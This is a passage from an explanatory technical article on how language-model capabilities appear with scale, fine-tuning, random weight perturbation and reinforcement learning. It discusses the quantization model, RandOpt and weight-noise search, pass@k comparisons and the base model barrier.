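When the network learns skill 50, it goes from failing all the examples that require that skill to solving all of them, but the average loss falls by only 2 percent.

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills a network learns is proportional to its size. Michaud and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of about 0.083 for six Pythia models. In the quantization model, a network with ten times as many weights would then learn ten times as many skills, but the reducible part of its loss would fall by only 17 percent. A seventh, larger model did not fit the trend, and they left it out of the measurement.

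The researchers tested the idea on a dataset of 500 parities, each computed from three of 100 shared bits. Extra inputs specified which parity to compute, and some parities came up much more often than others. As networks got wider or trained on more data, they learned the parities abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed an approximate power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that natural language has the same structure, because the researchers built the task from separate skills.

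The evidence from language is weaker. On some tokens, the Pythia models' loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. That could mean that most predictions draw on several skills, or that there are no separate skills. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

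To look for the skills directly, they grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of the smallest Pythia model's gradients on them. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.24 and an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory predicts an exponent of 1.08.

The theory also predicts how quickly loss falls during training. If a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn, the exponent for training steps should be α/(α + 1). With α = 1, halving the loss would require twice as many weights or four times as many steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for weights accurately but usually underestimates the one for steps, which means real networks usually improve faster during training than the model implies. One possible reason, raised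 by Michaud and colleagues, is that skills may depend on one another.

### Predicting where a capability will appear

Switching to a smooth score does not necessarily make a capability predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They followed the calculation from the probability of the correct answer to the final score and checked how closely the values at each stage tracked training compute.

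Multiple-choice scores depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the only alternative 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability that the small model does, but it picks the wrong answer.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. The share fell to about 40 percent when the measure was the correct answer's probability relative to the other options. The Brier score did no better, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This limits how useful the 2023 objection is for forecasting, since the Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps.

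Combining many tests can make trends clearer, as Gadre and colleagues, cited in the 2024 paper, found when they averaged over dozens of benchmarks. Recent frontier models roughly illustrate this. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen steadily. On ARC-AGI-3, a single benchmark of interactive puzzles, the best models went from solving almost none of the tasks to solving most of them within months in 2026. These were different models with different training, so the rise does not show a jump within one search.

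Researchers can also compare models by their loss instead of their size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports that scores on some tasks stay at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss falls below a threshold. The threshold was the same for models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text, and it still appeared with continuous scores.

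Suppose the loss is 2.5 for a model with 100 million weights, 2.33 with one billion and 2.18 with ten billion, and that a task requires a loss below 2.2. If the loss follows a power law towards a floor of 1.5, scores on the task will start to rise at about seven billion weights. A smaller model might cross the same threshold by training on more text.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested this idea on models that had to recall and continue sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models learned this from fewer training examples, but most models began to succeed at about the same loss. In one comparison, the smallest model began to succeed at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

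However, a threshold is hard to use for advance warning because researchers have to know where it is before any model has crossed it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues note that Du's team claims to predict capabilities only below the threshold.

Results from repeated runs also suggest that average loss doesn't determine the outcome. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5, training losses from different seeds formed a single smooth cluster, but losses on MMLU answers formed more than one. A threshold may therefore predict the result of a typical run but not of every run.

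Capabilities may appear in smaller models if those models are trained on more relevant examples. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, which Zhao and colleagues cite, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models further on examples of an emergent task, and some capabilities then appeared at smaller sizes. This suggests that the smaller models had enough capacity but that their original training included too few relevant examples. The Qwen2.5 experiments also suggest this, because when MMLU questions made up more than a fifth of the training mixture, all 80 of the models with 0.5 billion weights scored roughly at or above the level of guessing.

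## Why is search easier from a pretrained model?

Engineers usually start the search for a new capability from a base model rather than from random weights. A base model has been pretrained on broad data but not yet trained further for particular tasks (fine-tuned). It may already have many of the working parts that the new capability needs, so fine-tuning may only have to add one part or connect existing parts differently.

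The product of parts shows how much time this can save. Five weights that all start at 0.1 take about 333 units of time to bring the output to 0.5. If four of them are already at 1 and stay there, the fifth gets from 0.1 to 0.5 in about 0.6 units, because the loss slopes steeply along it. The fifth weight could even start at exactly zero, since that point is no longer a saddle point.

### Fine-tuned copies of one model

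The first detailed evidence came from image classifiers. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed in one region of low loss, with weights close together and similar features (the patterns a network's units respond to). The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) reports that networks trained from random starts ended up in different regions, farther apart, with different features and different mistakes. Curved low-loss paths can still connect these networks (mode connectivity), but a straight path seems to be enough between fine-tuned copies of one model.

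Pretraining has benefits besides reused features. Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on images whose blocks they had shuffled, which destroys the shapes of objects. Pretraining still helped somewhat, because the networks had learned low-level statistics of images.

### Intrinsic dimension

Fine-tuning a language model can succeed even when gradient descent may move the weights in only a few hundred directions. To test this, researchers write the weights as

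θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of D pretrained weights, z is a much shorter list of d numbers that starts at zero, and P is a fixed random matrix that turns those d numbers into a change in all D weights. Gradient descent trains only z. The researchers repeat this with larger values of d. The task's intrinsic dimension for that model is the smallest d that reaches 90 percent of ordinary fine-tuning's performance.

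*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied this to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more than 100 million weights. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, 200 numbers were enough. Intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on, and it tended to be lower in larger models after the same number of pretraining updates.

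Random directions may be good enough for a geometric reason. In three dimensions, a line in a random direction almost always misses another line but almost always hits a plane. If a task imposes k conditions on D weights, its solutions form a surface of D − k dimensions, and about k random directions are enough to reach it, provided the surface is nearby and fairly flat. In this picture, a low intrinsic dimension means that few conditions remain to be met after pretraining. The 200 numbers do not contain the capability by themselves, because they work only in combination with the pretrained weights.

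*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a study by Morris and colleagues in which models learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters. But the useful directions change during training. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) overtrained small models on one task until they got worse at another, then briefly retrained them on the original mixture. The directions that mattered for recovery drifted substantially within 100 steps. The first few recovery steps predicted the rest much better than any set of directions fixed in advance, and in small language models they spanned 77 percent of the total movement.

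### Strengthening a circuit that already exists

Few studies have looked at which internal parts fine-tuning changes. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined entity tracking, the ability to follow things and their properties through a text. The circuit that did this in the base model remained in three fine-tuned versions and worked the same way, with some additional components. Copying internal activity from one model into another showed how fine-tuning had improved the circuit. We would expect this if gradient descent follows the steepest slopes, because a small improvement to a working circuit lowers the loss immediately. However, the study covers only one task and doesn't show when during fine-tuning the improvement occurs.

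### Guessing weights and taking a vote

If pretraining leaves so little to do, even random guessing might find improvements. Gan and Isola tested this by adding random noise to every weight of a model and scoring the result. They define solution density as the probability that such a change improves the score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

s is the score on a task, and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each weight. If 120 of 1,000 altered copies score at least 5 percentage points higher than the original, the density at that margin is about 0.12.

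They measured density on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, at σ = 0.005. It rose steadily with model size at every margin they report. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the share of altered copies that at least matched the original rose from 0 percent for the smallest model to 64 percent for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 to 60 percent.

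Some of this trend may exist because larger models tolerate noise better, rather than because they have more improvements to find. All the models received noise of the same size (σ = 0.005), which may be too much for a small one. With noise of 0.001 to 0.003, Gan and Isola's method raised the smallest model's GSM8K score by 14 points.

They also found that altered copies of larger models were more specialised. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. The result is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated, and it was higher for larger models. Unrelated rankings are weak evidence of specialisation, though, because they would also occur if the copies had identical abilities and their scores differed only by chance.

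The method they built on these findings, called RandOpt, has four steps:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with different random noise in its weights.
2. Score every copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Let these 50 copies answer each new question, and take the most common answer.

The method calculates no gradients and updates the weights only once. Evolution strategies start with the same kind of noise but combine all the scores into one step for a single model, as *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) points out.

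Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with evolution strategies (ES) and with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, using about the same amount of training computation for each. The table shows some of the accuracies in percent. OLMo-3 is a family of models with public training data. Its "instruct" version and the Qwen2.5 models here had already had some fine-tuning.

| Model | Task | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt |
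|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | GSM8K | 39.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| OLMo-3 instruct, 7 billion | Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-3 instruct, 7 billion | Classifying chemical reactions | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |
| OLMo-3 base, 7 billion | Python programming | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 |

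RandOpt matched or beat the other three methods in most of the paper's comparisons, but it voted over 50 answers, while they each gave one. When Gan and Isola added voting to the other three, each reached about 79 percent on Countdown with the 7-billion-weight OLMo-3 instruct model, closing more than half of their gap with RandOpt. A single model can also keep much of the gain. After Gan and Isola fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on answers from the 50 copies, its GSM8K score rose from 58.8 to 74.9 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for the vote.

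### Why guessing works with a billion weights

A random direction in a space with a billion dimensions is almost perpendicular to any useful one, so guessing seems hopeless. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko explain why it isn't. Suppose a small change δ in the weights changes the score by about a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + ..., where aᵢ is the slope of the score for weight i. If every δᵢ is random noise with standard deviation σ, this sum has standard deviation σ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of the list of slopes. The number of weights does not appear. The best of N guesses therefore gains about

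σ‖a‖√(2 ln N)

For 5,000 guesses, the formula gives about 4σ‖a‖. On an unrelated task, whose slopes are perpendicular to these, the selected guess does no better or worse on average than any other guess.

Guessing still gains very little for the distance it moves the model. Adding noise of scale σ to D weights moves the model a distance of about σ√D. A gradient step of that length would gain σ√D‖a‖ if the slopes a stayed the same. With a billion weights, the best of 5,000 guesses gains about 0.01 percent as much.

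The formula assumes that the score changes almost in proportion to the noise. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that it did in Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights at noise of about 0.0001, a tenth of the smallest that RandOpt used. In a second paper, *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026), they report that ranking random changes by slope worked well at noise up to 0.001 and less well by 0.01. In that study, however, they altered small matrices added to the models rather than the full set of weights.

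### Three regimes in a small network

To find out what makes guessing work, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves. It predicted a curve's next value from the recent ones, then used its own predictions to extend the curve further. After each kind of pretraining, they made 1,000 noisy copies of the network and checked how well the best ones continued a straight line.

- Without pretraining, no copy came close. Small noise hardly changed the predictions, and larger noise changed them without producing good ones.
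- After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, the original network often continued the line with the wrong shape. The noisy copies produced many different continuations, and the best of them followed the line.
- After pretraining only on lines, the original network was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it.

Gan and Isola call the second case a thicket because many good solutions lie close together. They call the third a plateau, meaning here that the network has no room left to improve, not that its search has stalled.

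In the second case, the network could already continue lines because its pretraining had included them. It had to decide which of several known shapes to continue, and noise shifted that decision. The experiment thus reproduces the effect when the answer is one of the things the network has already learned.

Language models seem to need enough pretraining too. RandOpt failed on GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights and on untrained models of every size tested. Its gains on Countdown rose quickly starting at about 1.5 billion weights. *Neural Thickets* says in its conference abstract that good solutions are rare around models that are small or "insufficiently trained".

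### Formatting or reasoning?

A model can lose marks on a benchmark by giving the right number in the wrong format. Gan and Isola therefore sorted RandOpt's answers to 1,319 GSM8K questions, using the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. RandOpt's vote got 86.7 percent right under strict marking. The original model had failed on some of these questions, giving the right number in the wrong format on 19.0 percent of the full set and a wrong number on another 12.3 percent. Only 0.7 percent were questions that the original model got right and RandOpt got wrong.

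About three fifths of the newly correct answers came from formatting and two fifths from better numbers. GRPO's gains also came partly from formatting. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56 percent under strict marking, well below the 79.8 percent in the paper's main comparison, so the split can't be applied directly to the gain of about 7 points reported there.

Better reasoning in any single copy contributed at most 12.3 percent. That figure comes from comparing one answer from the original model with a vote among 50 copies, and voting can correct occasional mistakes even if no copy reasons better than the original.

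### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains with Gan and Isola's code, then asked whether the gains depended on the weights at all. Adding noise to one component in the model's first layer recovered at least 85 percent of the gain on Countdown. The team then left the whole network unchanged and added noise to its output.

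In these tests, the model always wrote the next token with the highest score. Dufour and colleagues gave each copy a fixed list of random bonuses and penalties for the tokens, so one copy might favour the word "so" and avoid the word "then" in every answer. As before, they scored the copies, kept 50 and took a vote. For comparison, they also had the original model answer each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling and took the most common answer. The table gives accuracies in percent.

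| Model | Task | Original | Noise in weights | Noise in output | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | GSM8K | 81.0 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| OLMo-3 instruct, 7 billion | Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo-3 instruct, 7 billion | MATH-500, competition problems | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
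| OLMo-3 instruct, 7 billion | Classifying chemical reactions | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

The two kinds of noise gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Output noise did better in three of the remaining six and worse in the other three. Voting alone explained much of the gain for stronger models. This contradicts one of the original comparisons, in which Gan and Isola reported only 66.8 percent for sampling and voting with OLMo-3 on Countdown. Weaker models also benefited from the selection step, because too many of their unselected answers were wrong.

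Individual copies were less expert than they had looked. On Countdown, the best copy of OLMo-3 gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. Luck can easily produce such a difference. If 5,000 models each had a two-thirds chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, independently of one another, the best would score about 12 points above average. Real copies share many mistakes, so luck matters less, but the top scorer's result still overstates its ability. Averaging the weights of the selected copies into one model raised the score by less than 2 points.

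Some of the improvement on the chemistry task required no knowledge of chemistry. Both kinds of noise brought every Qwen2.5 model to exactly 31.9 percent, the score for always naming the most common type of reaction. The model with 1.5 billion weights rose more than 25 points to reach that score.

Dufour and colleagues found that RandOpt's procedure succeeds even when the weights never change, so its success is weaker evidence that experts are dense around a pretrained model. They do not claim that nothing useful lies near the model, and their language experiments stopped at 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured the highest densities at 32 billion.

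### A better score is not always a new capability

Output noise does not change the network's internal workings, so any gain it produces must come from computations the original model could already perform. A low score can therefore understate a model's ability. The 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model solved only 0.3 percent of Countdown problems when it always wrote the highest-scoring token, but 12.8 percent with output noise and a vote.

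Evidence suggests that most of the weight noise in these experiments adjusted existing computations, although noise could in principle assemble a new mechanism. If a mechanism needs several parts that do nothing alone, the benefit of changing them together appears only in terms that multiply the changes. Dufour and colleagues predicted the effect of weight noise on OLMo-3 from the slopes alone, which leaves those terms out. At the noise level they used, the prediction was right in 89.7 percent of cases where noise changed the highest-scoring token. They tested this only on fixed stretches of text for a single task, and small differences can grow as a model writes a long answer.

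Another reason for doubt comes from problems that need an unusually good answer. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) used language models to search for ways to pack circles tightly. Fine-tuning with evolution strategies raised the average quality of the solutions, but the best single solution came when the researchers did not update the weights. Adding random noise to the weights made the solutions more varied, but ordinary sampling from the unaltered model found better ones. Gan and Isola themselves leave open how far guessing can go beyond the original model's abilities. Their gains levelled off with more guesses and larger models, and they suggest that further progress may require a longer and more structured search.

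A fairer test of a new capability would sample the base model many times and check whether it ever answers correctly. The result also matters for understanding the limits of reinforcement learning.

### When a pretrained start gets in the way

Training can also leave a network less able to learn something new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause in ReLU networks is that earlier training can make a neuron's input negative on every example. The neuron's output is then always zero, and so are the gradients for its incoming weights. Gradient descent can't change those weights, so the neuron stays inactive unless changes elsewhere in the network make its input positive again.

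Working features can also slow learning if the new task needs them to do something else. Suppose a product of three weights has learned to output 1, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.99, and must now output −1. One weight has to change sign, but all three first shrink towards the saddle point at zero, where the slopes are small, and the output takes about 20 units of time to reach −0.5. Starting from less developed weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 takes only about 7 units, although their product also has the wrong sign. The loss falls throughout in both cases, so the old solution lengthens the plateau but doesn't create a barrier.

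*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* found a related problem in language models when pretraining goes on too long. Updates for different tasks can also interfere with each other. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko applied updates for two tasks in succession to nine models with 82 million to 7 billion weights. In more than a third of the combinations of model and task pair, the order of the updates mattered even when they were small enough for the slopes to predict the effect of each update on its own.

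The breadth of pretraining also affects how easy search is. In Gan and Isola's curve experiment, the noisy copies of a network pretrained on a single type of curve varied little. Such a network is an excellent starting point for the task it was trained on, but when the task changes, a search has few alternatives to try.

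## Can reinforcement learning teach a model what it almost never gets right?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers a model gives, so the base model's success rate matters for training as well as for judging whether a capability is new.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

Suppose a problem has one right answer, which the model gives with probability p. The reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other, so the average reward is p. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, changes the weights after each attempt by

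θ ← θ + ηr∇log p(y)

Here y is the answer the model wrote, r is its reward, and ∇log p(y) is the direction that raises the probability of y fastest. The update makes a right answer more probable, but a wrong answer leaves the weights unchanged because its reward is 0.

In the simplest case, a single weight w sets the success rate through p = 1/(1 + e^−w). The slope of log p with respect to w is 1 − p. A right answer comes up with probability p, so the average update from rewards is proportional to p(1 − p). If a teacher showed the model the right answer every time, the update would be proportional to 1 − p. At a success rate of 1 percent, learning from rewards is therefore a hundred times slower at first. Solving both equations gives these times, in the same units as for the product of parts.

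| Starting success rate | Time to reach 50%, from rewards | Time to reach 50%, from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 10.2 |

The average reward rises throughout, so this is a plateau rather than a barrier. But the table is calculated from the exact average slope. In practice, training has to estimate the slope from a limited number of attempts, and if none of them succeeds, the estimate is zero.

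Most reinforcement learning for language models now compares attempts with one another. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. If one of 64 attempts succeeds, the average is 1/64, so the success has an advantage of about 0.98 and each failure has one of about −0.02. If all 64 fail, or all 64 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

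If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group of N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 64 attempts, this is about 47 percent at a success rate of 1 percent, but only about 0.6 percent at a rate of 0.01 percent. At the lower rate, training would go through about 157 groups, or 10,000 attempts, for each group the model could learn from.

### How many successes does a run need?

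One success may not be enough, because later updates can undo its effect. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes are needed in a small world where the researchers controlled what the base model had learned. They trained language models from scratch on millions of text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest four times out of five, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, it is better to switch to the hammer. The researchers varied how often the puzzles showed this switch, then trained the models with GRPO.

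Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned to for all nine, and 19 fell in between. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of the 90 runs learned it. In these runs, the probability of choosing the hammer, already low in the base model, fell by between a quarter and a half because training kept rewarding the key, which usually worked.

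The expected number of successful groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would succeed. To calculate it, the team added up the chance, for every group in the planned run, that at least one attempt would switch to the hammer and win. With about 10 expected successful groups, a run had a 10% chance of learning the switch. The chance rose to 50% with about 35 and 90% with about 80.

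Their standard run had 102,400 attempts, split into 1,600 groups of 64. A skill with a 1 percent success rate would produce about 760 successful groups, far more than enough, while one with a 0.01 percent rate would produce about 10. By this rule, a run would have about a one-in-ten chance of learning the rarer skill.

With more attempts, runs learned some things that had seemed impossible to learn. Of 20 runs with four or eight times the standard budget, 15 learned the 1-in-232 switch, almost exactly as predicted from the count. Repeating problems also helped. When runs trained on the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, the number that learned the switch rose from 1 to 10 out of 10.

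The threshold of 35 is unlikely to apply elsewhere. The models had at most 85 million weights, and even within the study, the threshold moved with changes to the learning rate, optimizer or model size. More generally, a low success rate makes a model less likely to learn within a given budget, but doesn't make learning impossible.

### One attempt or many

Language models trained by reinforcement learning score much higher on mathematics and programming, and many researchers took this as evidence of new reasoning abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

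The ranking of two models can depend on k. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it has a 90 percent chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they took Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama base model with 8 billion, and compared each with a version trained by GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards. The trained models scored higher when given one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage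 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two other trained models began with leads of nearly 30 points but eventually fell behind. Programming and visual reasoning tests gave similar results.

A base model could also reach a right answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those that a model solved at least once but on fewer than one attempt in 20. The base model solved 25 and gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming because a program has to pass every test.

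They conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, widened that range. The difference makes sense if learning depends on the solutions the model sees, because a stronger model's solutions can include steps the weaker one would almost never write.

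Longer training may give a different result. *ProRL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of tasks, and reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A base model that solves a problem several times in 128 attempts, with sound reasoning, can already find the solution, but not reliably. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt is right, so raising its success rate to 90 percent adds a capability even if no individual solution is new.

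A model that fails every test attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it occasionally. After 128 failures in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and after 1,024 failures it could be about 0.3 percent. Training makes many more attempts than testing does. A model with a success rate of 0.01 percent would most likely fail all 1,024 test attempts, but it would succeed about ten times in 100,000 training attempts. So when a trained model solves a "pass@1024 = 0" problem, meaning one the original model failed 1,024 times out of 1,024, training may have made a very rare success more common instead of teaching the model something new.

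When a model gets many attempts at a problem, it can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them at random would have about a 63 percent chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the right reasoning given an astronomical number of attempts, but they argue that base models succeed with practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

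The range of k tested also matters. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models with 7 to 9 billion weights kept a clear lead over their base versions as k increased, and presents this as a sign of new reasoning patterns. But its tests stopped at 16 attempts, and in Yue's experiments the base models often caught up only at larger values of k. In the invented example above, the trained model would still be ahead at 16.

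Pass@k measures whether a model solved a problem, not how. A model could learn to combine familiar operations in a new way on problems that its base version already solved by luck or by another method, and its score at large k would not change.

### New combinations of old skills

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) looks for such combinations in Countdown number puzzles, where every solution can be drawn as a tree of smaller calculations. The tree for (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) is balanced, with one calculation on each branch, while the tree for 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)) is a chain on the right. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and with tree shapes they had not seen in training. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones, and still had trouble with chains on the right.

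In *Select and Improve* (2026), whether reinforcement learning helped depended on what the model had seen beforehand. Each problem was a chain of small calculations in modular arithmetic, and the model had to use each result in the next calculation. Some calculations asked for the output of a formula, and others for the input that would give a certain output. All the models had learned the individual calculations, and some had also seen worked examples of two-part chains. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts greatly improved the models that had seen two-part chains, but did not improve the others.

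A low success rate on each part can't easily explain that failure. If a model got each part right half the time and passed the results along correctly, it would complete a five-part chain in about 3 percent of attempts, and a group of 64 would contain a success 87 percent of the time. The models without examples probably never passed results along, so they had no successes to learn from even though they knew the parts. The paper notes that its finding is in tension with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. The difference might come from how often each base model chained its skills before training, though neither result shows this.

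*Composition-RL* (2026) gives evidence from ordinary mathematics problems, using a method that joins two problems into one and adds the result to the training set. Compared with training on single problems only, this raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion. The models extended a skill to longer chains of problems than they had practised. But they started from scores of 40 percent or more, so this doesn't show what happens when a model almost never succeeds.

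*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) most directly challenges Yue's conclusion. It used families of programming tasks that the starting model failed on every test attempt. Rewarding the model only for passing all of a program's tests produced no progress. When the researchers gave partial credit for each test passed, the model began to improve, but it still passed all the tests in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, and its progress soon levelled off. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, and performance stayed low for a while before jumping. By the end, pass@k had risen by nearly 100 percentage points.

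Such a jump is hard to explain as the model choosing better among solutions it already found often. It is consistent with a plateau, since a model that succeeds less than 1 percent of the time can still succeed occasionally, and each success makes the next more likely. The paper calls the jump grokking, but it is an improvement in training reward, unlike the delayed success on unseen examples in modular addition.

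### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) calculates how much feedback a model needs to go beyond what its base version can produce. It compares an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, with a process reward, which also depends on each intermediate step.

Suppose an answer consists of ten steps, each with ten options, and only one of the 10 billion possible sequences is right. If the base model is no more likely to produce the right sequence than any other, and the only feedback is a mark for the whole answer, a search may need about 10 billion trials. If a process reward checks each step as the model takes it, finding the right first step takes about ten trials. The search can then keep that step and move on to the next, so the whole answer takes about 100 single-step trials.

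With k options per step and N steps, the worst-case number of reward checks grows as kᴺ with outcome rewards and as Nk with process rewards. Process rewards therefore make the number of checks proportional to the length of the answer rather than exponential in it. The easier terms of a staircase target help a network learn a parity in roughly the same way.

A good base model avoids the worst case. If it already gives the right answer with probability α, the number of checks needed with outcome rewards grows only as 1/α, so a 1 percent success rate requires hundreds of checks rather than billions. The difficulty comes from problems the base model almost never solves. Suppose that, out of 100 ten-step problems, the model has a 10 percent chance on each of 90 and can only guess on the other ten. Reducing the error rate to 20 percent would take about ten trials per problem. Reducing it to 5 percent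 would require solving some of the problems where the model can only guess, which would raise the number of trials to about 10 billion.

The paper calls this the base model barrier, but it is closer to a plateau too long for any practical search to cross. Unlike at a barrier in a loss landscape, the model doesn't have to get worse before it improves.

These results hold for a simplified model:

- The network's internal features are fixed, and training changes only a final linear layer that turns them into probabilities for the next token.
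- Every problem has exactly one acceptable response.
- Some setting of that layer ranks the right token above every alternative at every step, by at least a fixed margin.
- The process reward is always accurate.

The exponential scaling is also a worst case. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that on some problems no method can do much better with outcome rewards, but natural tasks may be easier. Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, and training on one problem can change a network's features in ways that help with another. In one run in the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the network never tried the hammer on a particular rule, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit from the other rules.

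The paper's experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it. In an artificial task with answers of 128 tokens, the base model's chance of success was below one in a trillion on 4 of 32 problem types. Outcome rewards didn't improve its performance on any of the four, but process rewards did. But with about 4 million attempts in total, a success on any of the four would have been extraordinary. The researchers also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning and other training had improved it on most of them, but both versions scored zero on the hardest. They made only 64 attempts per problem, too few to distinguish an impossible problem from one with a success rate of 1 percent.

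The base model still matters with process rewards. A language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at each step, so guessing a 1,000-token answer could take 100 million single-step trials. If the base model gives every right token at least a 10 percent chance, about 10,000 trials are enough. Its chance of writing the whole answer unaided could still be as low as 10 to the power of −1,000.

### How far partial credit reaches

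Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues argued in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026) that the supposed limits of reinforcement learning come from sparse rewards. A sparse reward is zero for everything except complete success, while a dense one also gives credit for partial progress. The researchers claim that a dense, correct reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces.

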